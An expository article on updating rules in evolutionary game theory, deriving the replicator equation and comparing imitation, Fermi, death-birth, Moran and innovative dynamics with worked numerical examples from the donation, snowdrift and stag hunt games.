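# Updating rules in evolutionary game theory and how they change the dynamics

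## The games, the replicator equation and what an updating rule adds

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 with a paper on why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. Economists, sociologists and physicists later used the models to study people, especially why they help strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off.

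An evolutionary game model needs a game (what each behaviour earns against each other behaviour), a pattern of contact (who meets whom) and an updating rule, the procedure by which an individual keeps or changes its strategy. Economists call the updating rule a revision protocol. Many modellers skip it and go straight from the game to the replicator equation. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) note in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* that this is still the field's most widely used equation after half a century. The shortcut is valid for some updating rules, but under others the same game can end differently, and cooperation that would die out under the replicator equation may survive.

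### Strategies, payoffs and shares

A strategy is what an individual does in a game, such as cooperating or defecting, and a payoff is the number it earns from an encounter. Classical game theory is about a rational player who works out which strategy is best. Evolutionary game theory, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary game dynamics*, is about a population of players who already have strategies, and the strategies with higher payoffs spread. The population share of a strategy is the fraction of individuals using it. If 300 people out of 1,000 cooperate, the share of cooperators, x, is 0.3. The theory studies how payoffs depend on these shares and how the shares change in response to the payoffs.

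The meaning of a payoff depends on the field. In biology it measures fitness, which is reproductive success relative to some baseline. In economics it measures utility, which Sandholm (2007) describes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* as a numerical representation of preferences. Strategies also spread differently, since a successful strain of bacteria leaves more descendants while a successful habit among people is imitated. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that imitation takes very little thinking, because a player only has to copy someone who is doing better.

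### Four games in one matrix

With two strategies and two interchangeable players, a game has four payoffs. By convention R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff of a defector who meets a cooperator, and S the "sucker's" payoff of that cooperator. As long as R is larger than P, one can subtract P from all four numbers and divide them by R − P, which leaves only S and T free:

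| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | S |
| Defect | T | 0 |

The type of game now depends on two comparisons. Defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating against a cooperator if T is above 1, and against a defector if S is below 0.

| Game | S | T | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | above 0 | below 1 | cooperate | cooperate |
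| Stag hunt | below 0 | below 1 | cooperate | defect |
| Snowdrift | above 0 | above 1 | defect | cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | below 0 | above 1 | defect | defect |

In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the snowdrift game, which biologists know as hawk-dove, two people are stuck at either end of a blocked road. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

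Most work on updating rules uses the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. If b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector earns 5. Dividing these payoffs by 4 gives S = −0.25 and T = 1.25.

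In general S = −c/(b − c) and T = b/(b − c), so S + T = 1, and donation games occupy only a line in the region of prisoner's dilemmas. A defector in a donation game saves exactly c against any opponent. This special property makes the algebra easy, but it also means that a theorem about the donation game need not hold for prisoner's dilemmas in general.

### The replicator equation, solved for two strategies

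Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker wrote down the replicator equation in 1978. Each strategy's share grows, per head of its users, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In symbols,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄),

where xᵢ is the share of strategy i, πᵢ its payoff and π̄ the average payoff of everybody.

Suppose the population is well mixed, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability x and earns x + S(1 − x) on average. A defector earns Tx. Since the average payoff is itself a mixture of these two numbers, the equation for the share of cooperators reduces to

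dx/dt = x(1 − x) [S − (S + T − 1)x].

The term in square brackets is the payoff advantage of cooperators over defectors, and its sign determines whether the share of cooperators rises or falls. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change, which is slow when either strategy is rare.

For the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, S + T − 1 is zero and the bracket is −0.25 at every value of x, so the share of cooperators falls from any mixed starting point. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by exactly the factor exp(−0.25t). A population that begins with 90% cooperators falls to 50% at about t = 8.8, to 10% at t = 17.6 and to 1% at t = 27.2. In the original payoffs the bracket is −c, or −1, and the same decline takes a quarter of the time. The benefit b does not appear in this bracket, so raising it would not help cooperation, because cooperators and defectors receive help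 equally often in a well-mixed population.

The other games can have a resting point in between, where the bracket is zero:

x* = S/(S + T − 1).

In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) use a snowdrift game with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for a lone cooperator, 5 for a defector who exploits a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. Dividing by 3 gives S = 1/3 and T = 5/3. If x is the fraction of cooperators, their payoff minus that of defectors is then 1/3 − x, which is zero at the equilibrium x* = 1/3. Cooperators earn more than defectors and increase when x is below 1/3, and they earn less and decline when x is above it, so the mixture is stable.

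Their stag hunt has payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 2 in the same order. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 4 gives S = −0.25 and T = 0.75, so x* = 1/2, and the bracket is −0.25 + 0.5x. The bracket is now negative below one half, where cooperators decline until none are left, and positive above it, where they increase until everyone cooperates, so x* is an unstable equilibrium. The sucker's payoff is −0.25, as in the donation game above. Only the temptation has changed, from 1.25 to 0.75, and this lets cooperation take over in any population that starts with a majority of cooperators.

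In a harmony game, cooperators take over from any mixed starting population. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a game with two strategies has only three possible outcomes, apart from the trivial case where both always earn the same. One strategy drives out the other, the two coexist, or the starting point decides which one takes over.

### Weak and strong selection

Selection intensity measures how much payoffs affect who gets copied or who reproduces. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) write fitness as 1 + w × payoff, where w is the selection intensity and the 1 represents everything that affects fitness apart from the game. In the donation game with half the population cooperating, a cooperator earns 1.5 and a defector 2.5. At w = 0.01 their fitnesses are 1.015 and 1.025, a gap of one per cent, and chance dominates. At w = 1 they are 2.5 and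 3.5. Weak selection is the limit as w goes to zero.

In the replicator equation, changing the selection strength w only changes the speed of the dynamics, but in other models it can also change the outcome. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, show simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice under death-birth updating, in which a random site falls vacant and its neighbours compete to fill it. With T = 1.7, S = 0 and a selection strength of 0.01, the lattice behaved almost as if payoffs had no effect and soon ended up with only one strategy. At 0.1 it settled into a fluctuating mixture of cooperators and defectors. Theorists still prefer the limit of weak selection, because there they can treat the game as a small disturbance to random drift and get exact answers. At general selection strengths, the computation grows exponentially with population size,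 and exact treatment is feasible only on special structures such as stars.

The units of payoff also matter once selection intensity enters. Under the Fermi rule, an individual picks one other and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where β is the selection intensity and the payoff difference is the other's payoff minus its own. In a large donation-game population with b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector, so at β = 1 a defector who picks a cooperator copies it with probability 0.27. In the rescaled payoffs the gap is 0.25 and the probability becomes 0.44. Recovering the original model requires raising β to 4. A reported value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the payoff matrix.

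### What the equation takes for granted

Roca and colleagues list the assumptions behind the replicator equation:

- **The population is infinitely large.** In a finite one, luck counts. If payoffs have no effect, a single newcomer among N individuals still ends up taking over the whole population with probability 1/N, so once in a hundred tries in a group of 100.
- **Individuals meet at random**, so that each strategy earns its average payoff against the current population.
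- **There is no mutation.** A strategy's share changes only because its present users multiply or lose ground.
- **Growth is linear in the payoff difference.** Twice the advantage gives twice the growth.

Changing the updating rule can change the linear relation between payoff and growth. Under the rule Traulsen and Hauert call "imitate the better", individuals copy anyone who earns more, however small the gap. In the snowdrift game above, the payoff advantage of cooperators is seven times as large when 10% cooperate as when 30% do. The size of this advantage affects growth per head under the replicator equation, but not under "imitate the better". Under either rule, the population still ends up one-third cooperative. With two strategies and a large well-mixed population, a new rule usually changes how fast the population reaches equilibrium but not which equilibrium it reaches. Roca and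 colleagues found that differences between rules became crucial once the population had a network structure.

Some updating rules, called innovative, in effect relax the assumption that there is no mutation. They can introduce strategies absent from the population, because individuals consider options that nobody around them is using. Imitative rules can only spread strategies already present. For example, if everyone in a harmony game defects, the replicator equation keeps the share of cooperators x at 0, because there is no cooperator to copy, even though cooperating would give a higher payoff. Individuals who compared their options would start to cooperate at once.

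Tarnita and Traulsen identify another assumption that modellers seldom state, which is that the game is the only source of differences in fitness. They use the Lotka–Volterra equations, ecology's standard model of interacting populations, to study two types with different intrinsic growth rates. In their example, the interactions form a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators survive alongside defectors once the cooperators' intrinsic growth rate is more than 25% higher. They also discuss yeast, in which some cells make an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell. Because 99% of the product drifts away to other cells, the producers would die out under the replicator equation. In the laboratory they coexisted with non-producers, and an important reason is that the remaining 1% gives producers an advantage when they are rare. Changing the updating rule would not fix a model that left out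 this advantage. Tarnita and Traulsen consider the replicator equation a reasonable choice for human social behaviour.

### What a modeller has to settle

The choice of updating rule can matter even when everyone meets everyone. Sandholm compares five rules in rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes for winning and losing. Under the replicator equation, the shares of the three strategies circle the even mixture forever, but under the other four rules, all innovative, the population reaches that mixture.

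Results for a large well-mixed population may not hold in a small one or on a network. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under periodic switching of update rules on regular networks* (2023), the donation game under weak selection still follows an equation of the form dx/dt = α x(1 − x) for several updating rules on a regular network, where everyone has the same number k of neighbours. The updating rule affects only α, which also depends on b, c, k and the selection strength. In the well-mixed case, α was negative whatever the benefit. Under death-birth updating on a large network without triangles, α is positive when b/c exceeds k, according to a result reviewed by Wang and colleagues. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation therefore takes over if everyone has four neighbours and dies out if everyone has six.

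The usual argument for proportional imitation, the rule of copying a more successful individual with probability proportional to the payoff gap, is Karl Schlag's proof that it is optimal for individuals with limited information. This gives people a reason to use the rule, but only experiments can show whether they do.

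## Specifying the rule: who revises, whom they look at and how payoff counts

An updating rule needs more detail than "people copy successful neighbours". It must specify how often people reconsider their strategies, which neighbours they look at, how much better a neighbour has to be doing to be copied, and whether someone already doing well might keep their current strategy. Modellers specify these details differently, and the differences are large even in a small example.

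Suppose a defector earns 2 and has four neighbours, two cooperators who earn 4 and 1 and two defectors who earn 3 and 2. When it gets a chance to revise its strategy, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.125 under one common rule and 1 under another.

### The choices behind a rule

In many models one random individual revises at a time, while in others the whole population revises at once. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, consider simultaneous revision suitable for organisms synchronized by generations or seasons, and one-at-a-time revision better for many social systems. An individual's chance of revising can also depend on its payoff. Sandholm (2018), in *Minicourse on Evolutionary Game Theory*, lists imitation driven by dissatisfaction, in which individuals with low payoffs are more likely to switch than those with high payoffs.

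A revising player can look at one random neighbour, look at all its neighbours, or consider what another strategy would earn without looking at anyone. In Sandholm's formulas for a well-mixed population, proportional imitation and direct pairwise comparison differ in a single factor. Under proportional imitation, a player using strategy i switches to strategy j at rate xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊, where xⱼ is the share of players using j and [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊ is the payoff gain from switching, or zero if there is none. Under direct pairwise comparison, 1/n replaces xⱼ, where n is the number of strategies. The factor xⱼ makes proportional imitation an imitative rule, because it is zero for a strategy that nobody uses, so no one can switch to that strategy.

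Every rule with a formula below is also imitative. Modellers who want absent strategies to appear usually add mutation, a small probability of switching regardless of payoff. Szabó and Fáth note that without mutation, a finite population of imitators eventually becomes uniform and stays that way, although this can take extremely long in a large population.

Whether an individual's own payoff protects its strategy depends on the updating rule. Under death-birth updating it has no effect, because the individual dies before its neighbours compete for the site. A defector earning 100 is therefore as likely to lose its place as one earning 2.

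### Copying one neighbour

Write i for the individual that revises, j for a neighbour, π for payoff and k for the number of neighbours. Under proportional imitation, i picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability

(πⱼ − πᵢ)/Φ if πⱼ is larger than πᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The normaliser Φ must be at least as large as the biggest possible payoff difference, or the probability could exceed 1. Helbing's *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* dates the rule to 1992. The economist Karl Schlag later arrived at it in a different way and named it.

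Suppose payoffs can range from 0 to 4, so Φ = 4 is enough. The defector picks the cooperator earning 4 with probability 1/4 and then copies it with probability 2/4, which gives an overall probability of 0.125. It would never copy the cooperator earning 1. It might copy the defector earning 3, but its strategy would stay the same.

Roca and colleagues describe a variant in which the individual checks all its neighbours at once. The pairwise copying probabilities are 0.5 for the cooperator earning 4 and 0.25 for the defector earning 3, so the revising defector copies neither with probability 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. Otherwise it chooses between the two in proportion to those probabilities, so it becomes a cooperator with probability 0.625 × 2/3, or 0.42. This is more than three times the earlier probability, although the formula for each pair is unchanged.

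The Fermi rule, whose formula the first section gave, also starts by picking one neighbour at random. At β = 1 the defector copies the cooperator earning 4 with probability 0.88 and the one earning 1 with probability 0.27. It picks each of them a quarter of the time, so it turns cooperator with probability 0.29. Part of that probability comes from copying the cooperator who earns less than the defector, which proportional imitation rules out. As selection intensity increases, the probability of turning cooperator rises and then falls. It is 0.25 at β = 0, where the defector copies whomever it picks half the time. It approaches 0.25 again when β is very large, because the defector then almost always copies the richer cooperator if it picks that one, and almost never copies the poorer one.

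The name refers to the Fermi distribution in statistical physics. In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume used the same curve in the logit rule, in which players choose among their own options. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, applied it to copying a neighbour. They wanted a rule that required less intelligence of the players and suited their approximation method. They wrote the noise as K = 1/β, so their K = 0.1 corresponds to β = 10. Papers that use the copying rule, such as *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game*, often cite Blume for the noise term, although his players did not copy anyone.

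### Competing for a place

Geneticists began with births and deaths. In the Wright–Fisher process, which goes back to work by Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright around 1930, a new generation replaces the whole population. Each of the N offspring draws its parent independently, and individual i is the parent with probability

fᵢ/(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N),

where f is fitness. *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics*, an online textbook chapter, recommends the process for organisms with synchronised generations, such as annual plants. In 1958 the statistician Patrick Moran changed the model so that births and deaths happen one at a time. In the Moran process as game theorists use it, one individual reproduces with the probability above, and its copy replaces a random member of the population. The probability that a copy of i replaces one particular individual is therefore this fraction divided by N.

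Suppose the defector and its four neighbours were the entire population, with fitness equal to payoff. The two cooperators have 5 of the total fitness of 12. Under Wright–Fisher, each of the five places in the next generation goes to a cooperator with probability 5/12, so there is a 7% chance that cooperation disappears in a single generation. Under the Moran process, the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. It rises when a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, with probability 5/12 × 3/5 = 0.25, and falls when a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies, with probability 7/12 × 2/5 = 0.23.

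On a network, the order of birth and death matters. Under death-birth updating the death comes first, and neighbour j wins the empty site with probability

fⱼ/(sum of f over the neighbours of i),

so a cooperator takes our defector's place with probability 5/10. Under birth-death updating, the parent comes first, from the whole population and in proportion to fitness, and its copy replaces one of the parent's neighbours at random. On a regular network, neighbour j thus replaces i with probability (fⱼ/F)/k per step, where F is the total fitness of the population. The neighbourhood alone does not fix this number. If one of the four neighbours does replace the defector, however, the chance that it is a cooperator is again 5/10. The two rules differ in who loses a site. Death-birth puts everyone at equal risk, while under birth-death the neighbours of fit individuals lose their sites more often.

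The imitation-with-self rule adds the individual's own fitness to the competition:

fⱼ/(fᵢ + sum of f over the neighbours of i).

The defector now beats everyone else, and so keeps its strategy, with probability 2/12. It turns cooperator with probability 5/12, or 0.42. Szabó and Fáth credit the rule to 1994 work by Martin Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and Robert May. The general form of the rule raises each payoff to a power before calculating the probabilities. With squares, the defector's chance of turning cooperator is 17/34, or 0.5, and with tenth powers it is 0.94.

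As the power grows, the probability of copying the highest earner approaches 1. The limit is unconditional imitation, which Nowak and May used in 1992: the individual copies the highest earner in its neighbourhood if that neighbour earns more than it does. Here the highest earner is the cooperator with 4, so the defector switches with probability 1. If that cooperator had earned 2.9, the defector earning 3 would have been the highest earner and the probability of switching would have been 0.

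| Rule | Probability that i adopts j's strategy | Our defector turns cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | 1 if j earns most and more than i, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Death-birth | fⱼ/(neighbours' total) | 0.5 |
| Imitation-with-self | fⱼ/(own fitness + neighbours' total) | 0.42 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | (1/k) × 1/(1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))) | 0.29 |
| Proportional imitation, Φ = 4 | (1/k) × max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0)/Φ | 0.125 |

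These are probabilities per opportunity to revise, so a low number may only mean slower change. The relative chances of copying the different neighbours matter more. Under proportional imitation the poorer cooperator is never copied, while under death-birth it accounts for a fifth of the probability that the reviser becomes a cooperator.

### Why copy in proportion to the difference?

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked which rule for choosing actions would serve a person who knows very little. In the model, people choose repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs that lie within known bounds. After each round, everyone sees what one other person did and earned, and forgets all earlier rounds. Schlag calls a rule "improving" if it never lowers expected payoff, whatever the payoff distributions are and whatever people are currently doing.

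Such a rule must be imitative, because an action the person has neither tried nor seen might be the worst one available, and switching to it could lower the expected payoff.

"Imitate if better" is imitative but not improving, because people see single payoffs and cannot tell a good action from a lucky one. Suppose a safe action always pays 4, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, which is 4.5 on average. A safe player who observes a risky one sees a higher payoff and switches 45% of the time. A risky player who observes a safe one has earned 0 and switches 55% of the time. More people therefore switch to the safe action than away from it, even though it pays less on average, and in a very large population everybody ends up using it.

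With proportional imitation and Φ = 10, a safe player who observes a risky one switches with probability 0.45 × 6/10 = 0.27, and a risky player who observes a safe one switches with probability 0.55 × 4/10 = 0.22. The difference, 0.05, is the difference in average payoffs divided by 10. Schlag proved that a rule is improving only if, when two people observe each other, the difference between their switching probabilities is proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Because this relationship is linear, the average difference in switching probabilities depends only on the average payoffs. With any other relationship, one can construct a gamble that leads imitators toward the option with the lower average payoff.

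Many rules meet this condition. The ones that improve payoffs fastest have the smallest possible normaliser, the width of the payoff range. Under one of them, a person copies with probability (highest possible payoff − own payoff)/range, without needing to know what the other person earned. In the example, the two switching probabilities are then 0.60 and 0.55. The difference is again 0.05, but people switch more than twice as often. Proportional imitation is the only one of these fastest rules under which people never copy a lower earner. It also involves the least switching and gives the smallest variance in the population's average payoff.

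Schlag's main model is a game against nature, in which an action's payoff does not depend on how many others use it, but his result also applies to people from two populations who meet at random. The result does not guarantee that a population in a social dilemma will do well. In a well-mixed donation game, proportional imitation leads everyone to defect, and the average payoff falls to zero. Even against nature, a finite population can settle on a poor action by chance. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) proves that this does not happen if the weight people give to imitation declines linearly. *Which one should I imitate?* recommends a variant of the rule for people who observe two others at a time.

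### Adding a constant or changing the units

The first section's table of games relied on subtracting P from all payoffs and dividing by R − P. This does not change which strategy is a best reply, but it can affect how the updating rule works.

Adding 10 to the payoff of the defector and of each neighbour doesn't change the probabilities under proportional imitation and the Fermi rule, which use only payoff differences, or under unconditional imitation, which uses only the payoff ranking. The other rules do change when fitness equals payoff. Under death-birth, the richer cooperator's odds of winning the empty site over the poorer one fall from 4:1 to 14:11. The total chance for cooperators happens to stay at 0.5, because the cooperating neighbours and the defecting neighbours had the same total payoff of 5 before the addition. Under imitation-with-self, that chance falls from 0.42 to 0.40.

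Adding a constant of this kind to payoffs weakens selection. The fitness formula 1 + w × payoff has the same effect. With w = 0.1, it equals one tenth of (10 + payoff), so it gives the same odds as adding 10.

Doubling all payoffs instead does not change unconditional imitation. It also leaves the ratios in death-birth and imitation-with-self unchanged if fitness equals payoff, but if fitness is 1 + w × payoff, it is equivalent to doubling w. Under the Fermi rule, rescaling payoffs amounts to changing β, and the probability that the defector copies the cooperator earning 4, once it has picked that cooperator, rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Proportional imitation is unaffected only if Φ doubles too. If Φ stays at 4, the defector's chance of turning cooperator doubles to 0.25.

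Negative payoffs, which the donation game produces, cannot serve as probabilities. Roca and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff possible in the neighbourhood before the competition, which is again a choice about selection strength. Other modellers use exponential fitness, exp(β × payoff), which is always positive. Adding a constant to every payoff then makes no difference, because it multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor. With exponential fitness at β = 1, our defector has a 0.68 chance of turning cooperator under death-birth updating, instead of 0.5.

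In a network with unequal degrees, adding 1 to every entry of the payoff matrix changes payoff differences if payoffs are totals over all neighbours. Someone with ten neighbours gains 10, while someone with two gains only 2. This can alter the results even under proportional imitation and unconditional imitation. Averaging payoffs over neighbours avoids the problem.

### Names with two meanings

"Pairwise comparison" can mean comparing oneself with another person, as in the Fermi rule, or comparing two strategies. Sandholm uses the phrase for both, calling the first "imitation via pairwise comparisons" and the second "direct pairwise comparison".

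The term "imitation" is even broader. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) uses it for the Moran process, unconditional imitation and the Fermi rule. *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics* uses "imitation dynamics" only for the Fermi rule, while in the network literature IM stands for imitation-with-self.

"Death-birth" is the easiest name to get wrong because its two versions look similar. Roca and colleagues use it for a formula that includes the individual's own payoff, so we call it imitation-with-self here. A reader who programmed the rule from the name alone would leave that term out of the denominator and get 0.5 instead of 0.42 for our defector's chance of cooperating.

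## Deriving the equation of motion for a large population

An updating rule describes what one individual does on one occasion. In a large well-mixed population, many individuals revise their strategies in any short period, so chance effects largely cancel out and we can turn the rule into an equation for the share of each strategy. The derivation follows the same steps for every rule.

### Inflow minus outflow

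Let ρᵢⱼ be the rate at which someone using strategy i switches to strategy j. In a population of N people, Nxᵢ of them use strategy i, so during a short time dt about Nxᵢρᵢⱼdt people move from i to j. Adding up the arrivals at strategy i, subtracting the departures and dividing by N dt gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

Sandholm calls this the mean dynamic. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people cooperate, that each cooperator switches to defection at rate 0.7, and that no defector switches. About two cooperators switch in 0.01 units of time, and the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per unit of time.

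Kurtz's theorem, from probability theory, justifies replacing the random process with its average. For any fixed length of time and margin of error, the probability that the population stays within that margin of the equation's solution throughout approaches 1 as N grows. The length of time must be fixed because, over a very long period, a finite population can leave a state that the equation's solution would never leave. Even near a stable state, the population's strategy shares fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√N, which Sandholm warns need not be negligible in fairly large populations.

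### From proportional imitation to the replicator equation

In the donation game, a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. Under proportional imitation, a cooperator meets a defector with probability 1 − x and copies it at a rate proportional to the gap c. If we rescale time to remove the normaliser Φ, cooperators switch at rate (1 − x)c and defectors never switch. The share of cooperators therefore changes at rate −cx(1 − x). With c = 1 and x = 0.3, this gives the loss of 0.21 in the example above.

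For any number of strategies, put ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊ into the mean dynamic:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊.

Both sums contain the factor xᵢxⱼ. For each j at most one of the two brackets is positive, and the first minus the second is always πᵢ − πⱼ, whichever payoff is larger. So

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where the last step uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. This is the replicator equation.

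*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) lists two other rules that lead to the replicator equation, in which people look at only one payoff. They copy whomever they meet either at a rate that rises linearly with that person's payoff, or at a rate K − πᵢ that falls linearly with their own. Under the second rule, with K = 10, b = 5, c = 1 and x = 0.3, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5. Cooperators therefore become defectors at a total rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 9.5 = 1.995, and defectors become cooperators at a total rate of 0.7 × 0.3 × 8.5 = 1.785. The difference is 0.21, the same as under proportional imitation, although about eighteen times as many people switch. Someone who records only the shares over time cannot tell these rules apart.

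### Payoffs from a single encounter

The derivation assumed that people compare average payoffs. They might instead compare their payoffs from the last game, which depend on whom each person met. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 4 or −1 and a defector earns 5 or 0. The largest possible gap between them is 6, so Φ = 6.

If half the population cooperates, the four combinations of payoffs are equally likely when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs. A defector who earned 0 copies a cooperator who earned 4 with probability 4/6. In the other three combinations the defector has earned more, and the cooperator copies it with probability 1/6, 1 or 1/6. On average, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 1/3 and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 1/6. The difference is 1/6, or c/Φ, the same as if they had compared average payoffs.

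In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) shows that this holds for any two-strategy game, including games with more than two players. The proof, which Fontanari admits is not rigorous, adds up the probabilities of all the ways an individual can end a time step with a given strategy. It drops two assumptions of an earlier proof by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*: that individuals compare average payoffs and that they sometimes copy a lower earner.

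The agreement, like Schlag's result in the previous section, depends on the rule being linear in the payoff difference. In the snowdrift game from the first section, "imitate the better" leads to one-third cooperators when people compare average payoffs, the same share as under the replicator equation. When they compare payoffs from a single game, a cooperator has earned 3 or 1, and both are more than a defector's 0 and less than a defector's 5. So the cooperator has done better if the defector's last partner defected, which has probability 1 − x, and worse otherwise. Switches in the two directions balance when half the population cooperates. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, they balance at 43%. A modeller who uses a nonlinear rule in a simulation therefore has to say how many games people play before they compare payoffs, because this can change the equilibrium as well as the speed.

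### Fermi copying

Suppose people compare average payoffs again. Under the Fermi rule a cooperator who picks a defector copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βc)), and a defector who picks a cooperator copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(βc)). Both kinds of meeting happen at the rate x(1 − x). The difference between the two probabilities is tanh(βc/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to its argument near zero and levels off at 1. Hence

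dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(βc/2).

With more strategies, each pair contributes such a term. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) calls the result a nonlinear replicator equation.

Under weak selection, tanh(βc/2) is nearly βc/2, so the equation is approximately the replicator equation running more slowly. The two equations differ more as β grows. Doubling the cost of cooperation from 1 to 2 doubles the speed under the replicator equation. Under Fermi copying, it multiplies the speed by only 1.65 at β = 1 and has practically no effect at β = 10, where people are already almost certain to copy the higher earner. The benefit b is absent here too because, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out, Fermi copying depends on a game's parameters only through the payoff difference.

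### Why the Moran process gives a different equation

In the Moran process the number of cooperators rises with probability (x f_C/f̄)(1 − x), where f_C and f_D are the fitnesses of cooperators and defectors and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The number falls with probability ((1 − x) f_D/f̄)x. Subtracting gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/f̄.

This equation, which biologists call the adjusted replicator equation, is the replicator equation divided by average fitness. The division arises because individuals compete for a fixed number of births, so a one-unit fitness advantage increases a type's share of births more when average fitness is low. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes evolution as fast in a population with low average fitness and slow in one with high average fitness.

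With fitness 1 + w × payoff, the donation game becomes

dx/dt = −wc x(1 − x)/(1 + w(b − c)x).

The benefit b reappears, but only in the denominator, which is positive. A larger benefit therefore slows the decline of cooperation but cannot reverse it.

Traulsen and colleagues checked the two equations against simulations of 200 individuals, starting with 10% defectors, with b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9. They simulated the Moran process, whose limit is the adjusted equation, and a linear copying rule, whose limit is the ordinary replicator equation. Defectors reach half the population at about t = 4.3 under the adjusted equation and t = 7.3 under the ordinary one. Each simulation followed its equation, with deviations that shrank in proportion to 1/N.

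In a single population, dividing every strategy's growth by the same positive number changes the speed but not the path. When two populations play against each other, each has its own average fitness, so dividing by it changes their speeds by different factors and can change the path. Traulsen and colleagues used Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", in which males are either faithful or philander, and females are either coy, meaning that they insist on a long courtship, or fast. When most females are coy, faithful males do better. Once most males are faithful, fast females do better because they avoid the long courtship. Philandering males then do better, which favours coy females again. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle the half-and-half mixture forever, while under the adjusted equation they converge to it. In finite populations, the shares spiral outward at any population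 size under linear copying, and spiral inward under the Moran process only above a critical size. John Maynard Smith, who introduced the adjusted equation, had asked which of the two equations better described evolution. According to Traulsen and colleagues, that depends on how individuals replace or copy one another.

### Rules that do not need anyone to copy

The innovative rules lack the factor xⱼ that ties imitation to the strategies already in use.

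**Direct pairwise comparison.** If the unit of time absorbs the factor 1/n from the previous section, people switch at rate [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊. The mean dynamic is

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊,

the Smith dynamic, after M. J. Smith, who used it in 1984 to study how drivers choose routes. In the donation game every cooperator leaves at rate c, whether or not there are defectors to see, so dx/dt = −cx.

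**Excess payoff.** A person considers another strategy at random, compares its payoff with the population average and switches at rate [πⱼ − π̄]₊. This gives the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, BNN for short:

dxᵢ/dt = [πᵢ − π̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [πⱼ − π̄]₊.

Defectors in the donation game earn cx more than the average, so dx/dt = −cx².

Under the best-response rule, people revise at rate 1 and always choose the strategy with the highest current payoff. If strategy i is the only best reply, its share grows at rate 1 − xᵢ and every other share xⱼ shrinks at rate xⱼ. In the donation game, the share x of cooperators therefore follows dx/dt = −x, whatever the cost of cooperating. The growth rates jump where two strategies tie for the highest payoff, because a tiny change in payoffs there can change which strategy everyone who revises chooses.

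**Logit choice.** People revise at rate 1 and choose strategy i with probability Lᵢ = exp(πᵢ/η)/Σⱼ exp(πⱼ/η), so dxᵢ/dt = Lᵢ − xᵢ. The noise level η plays the part of 1/β. As η approaches zero the rule approaches best response, and when η is very large people choose almost at random. In the donation game

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(c/η)) − x.

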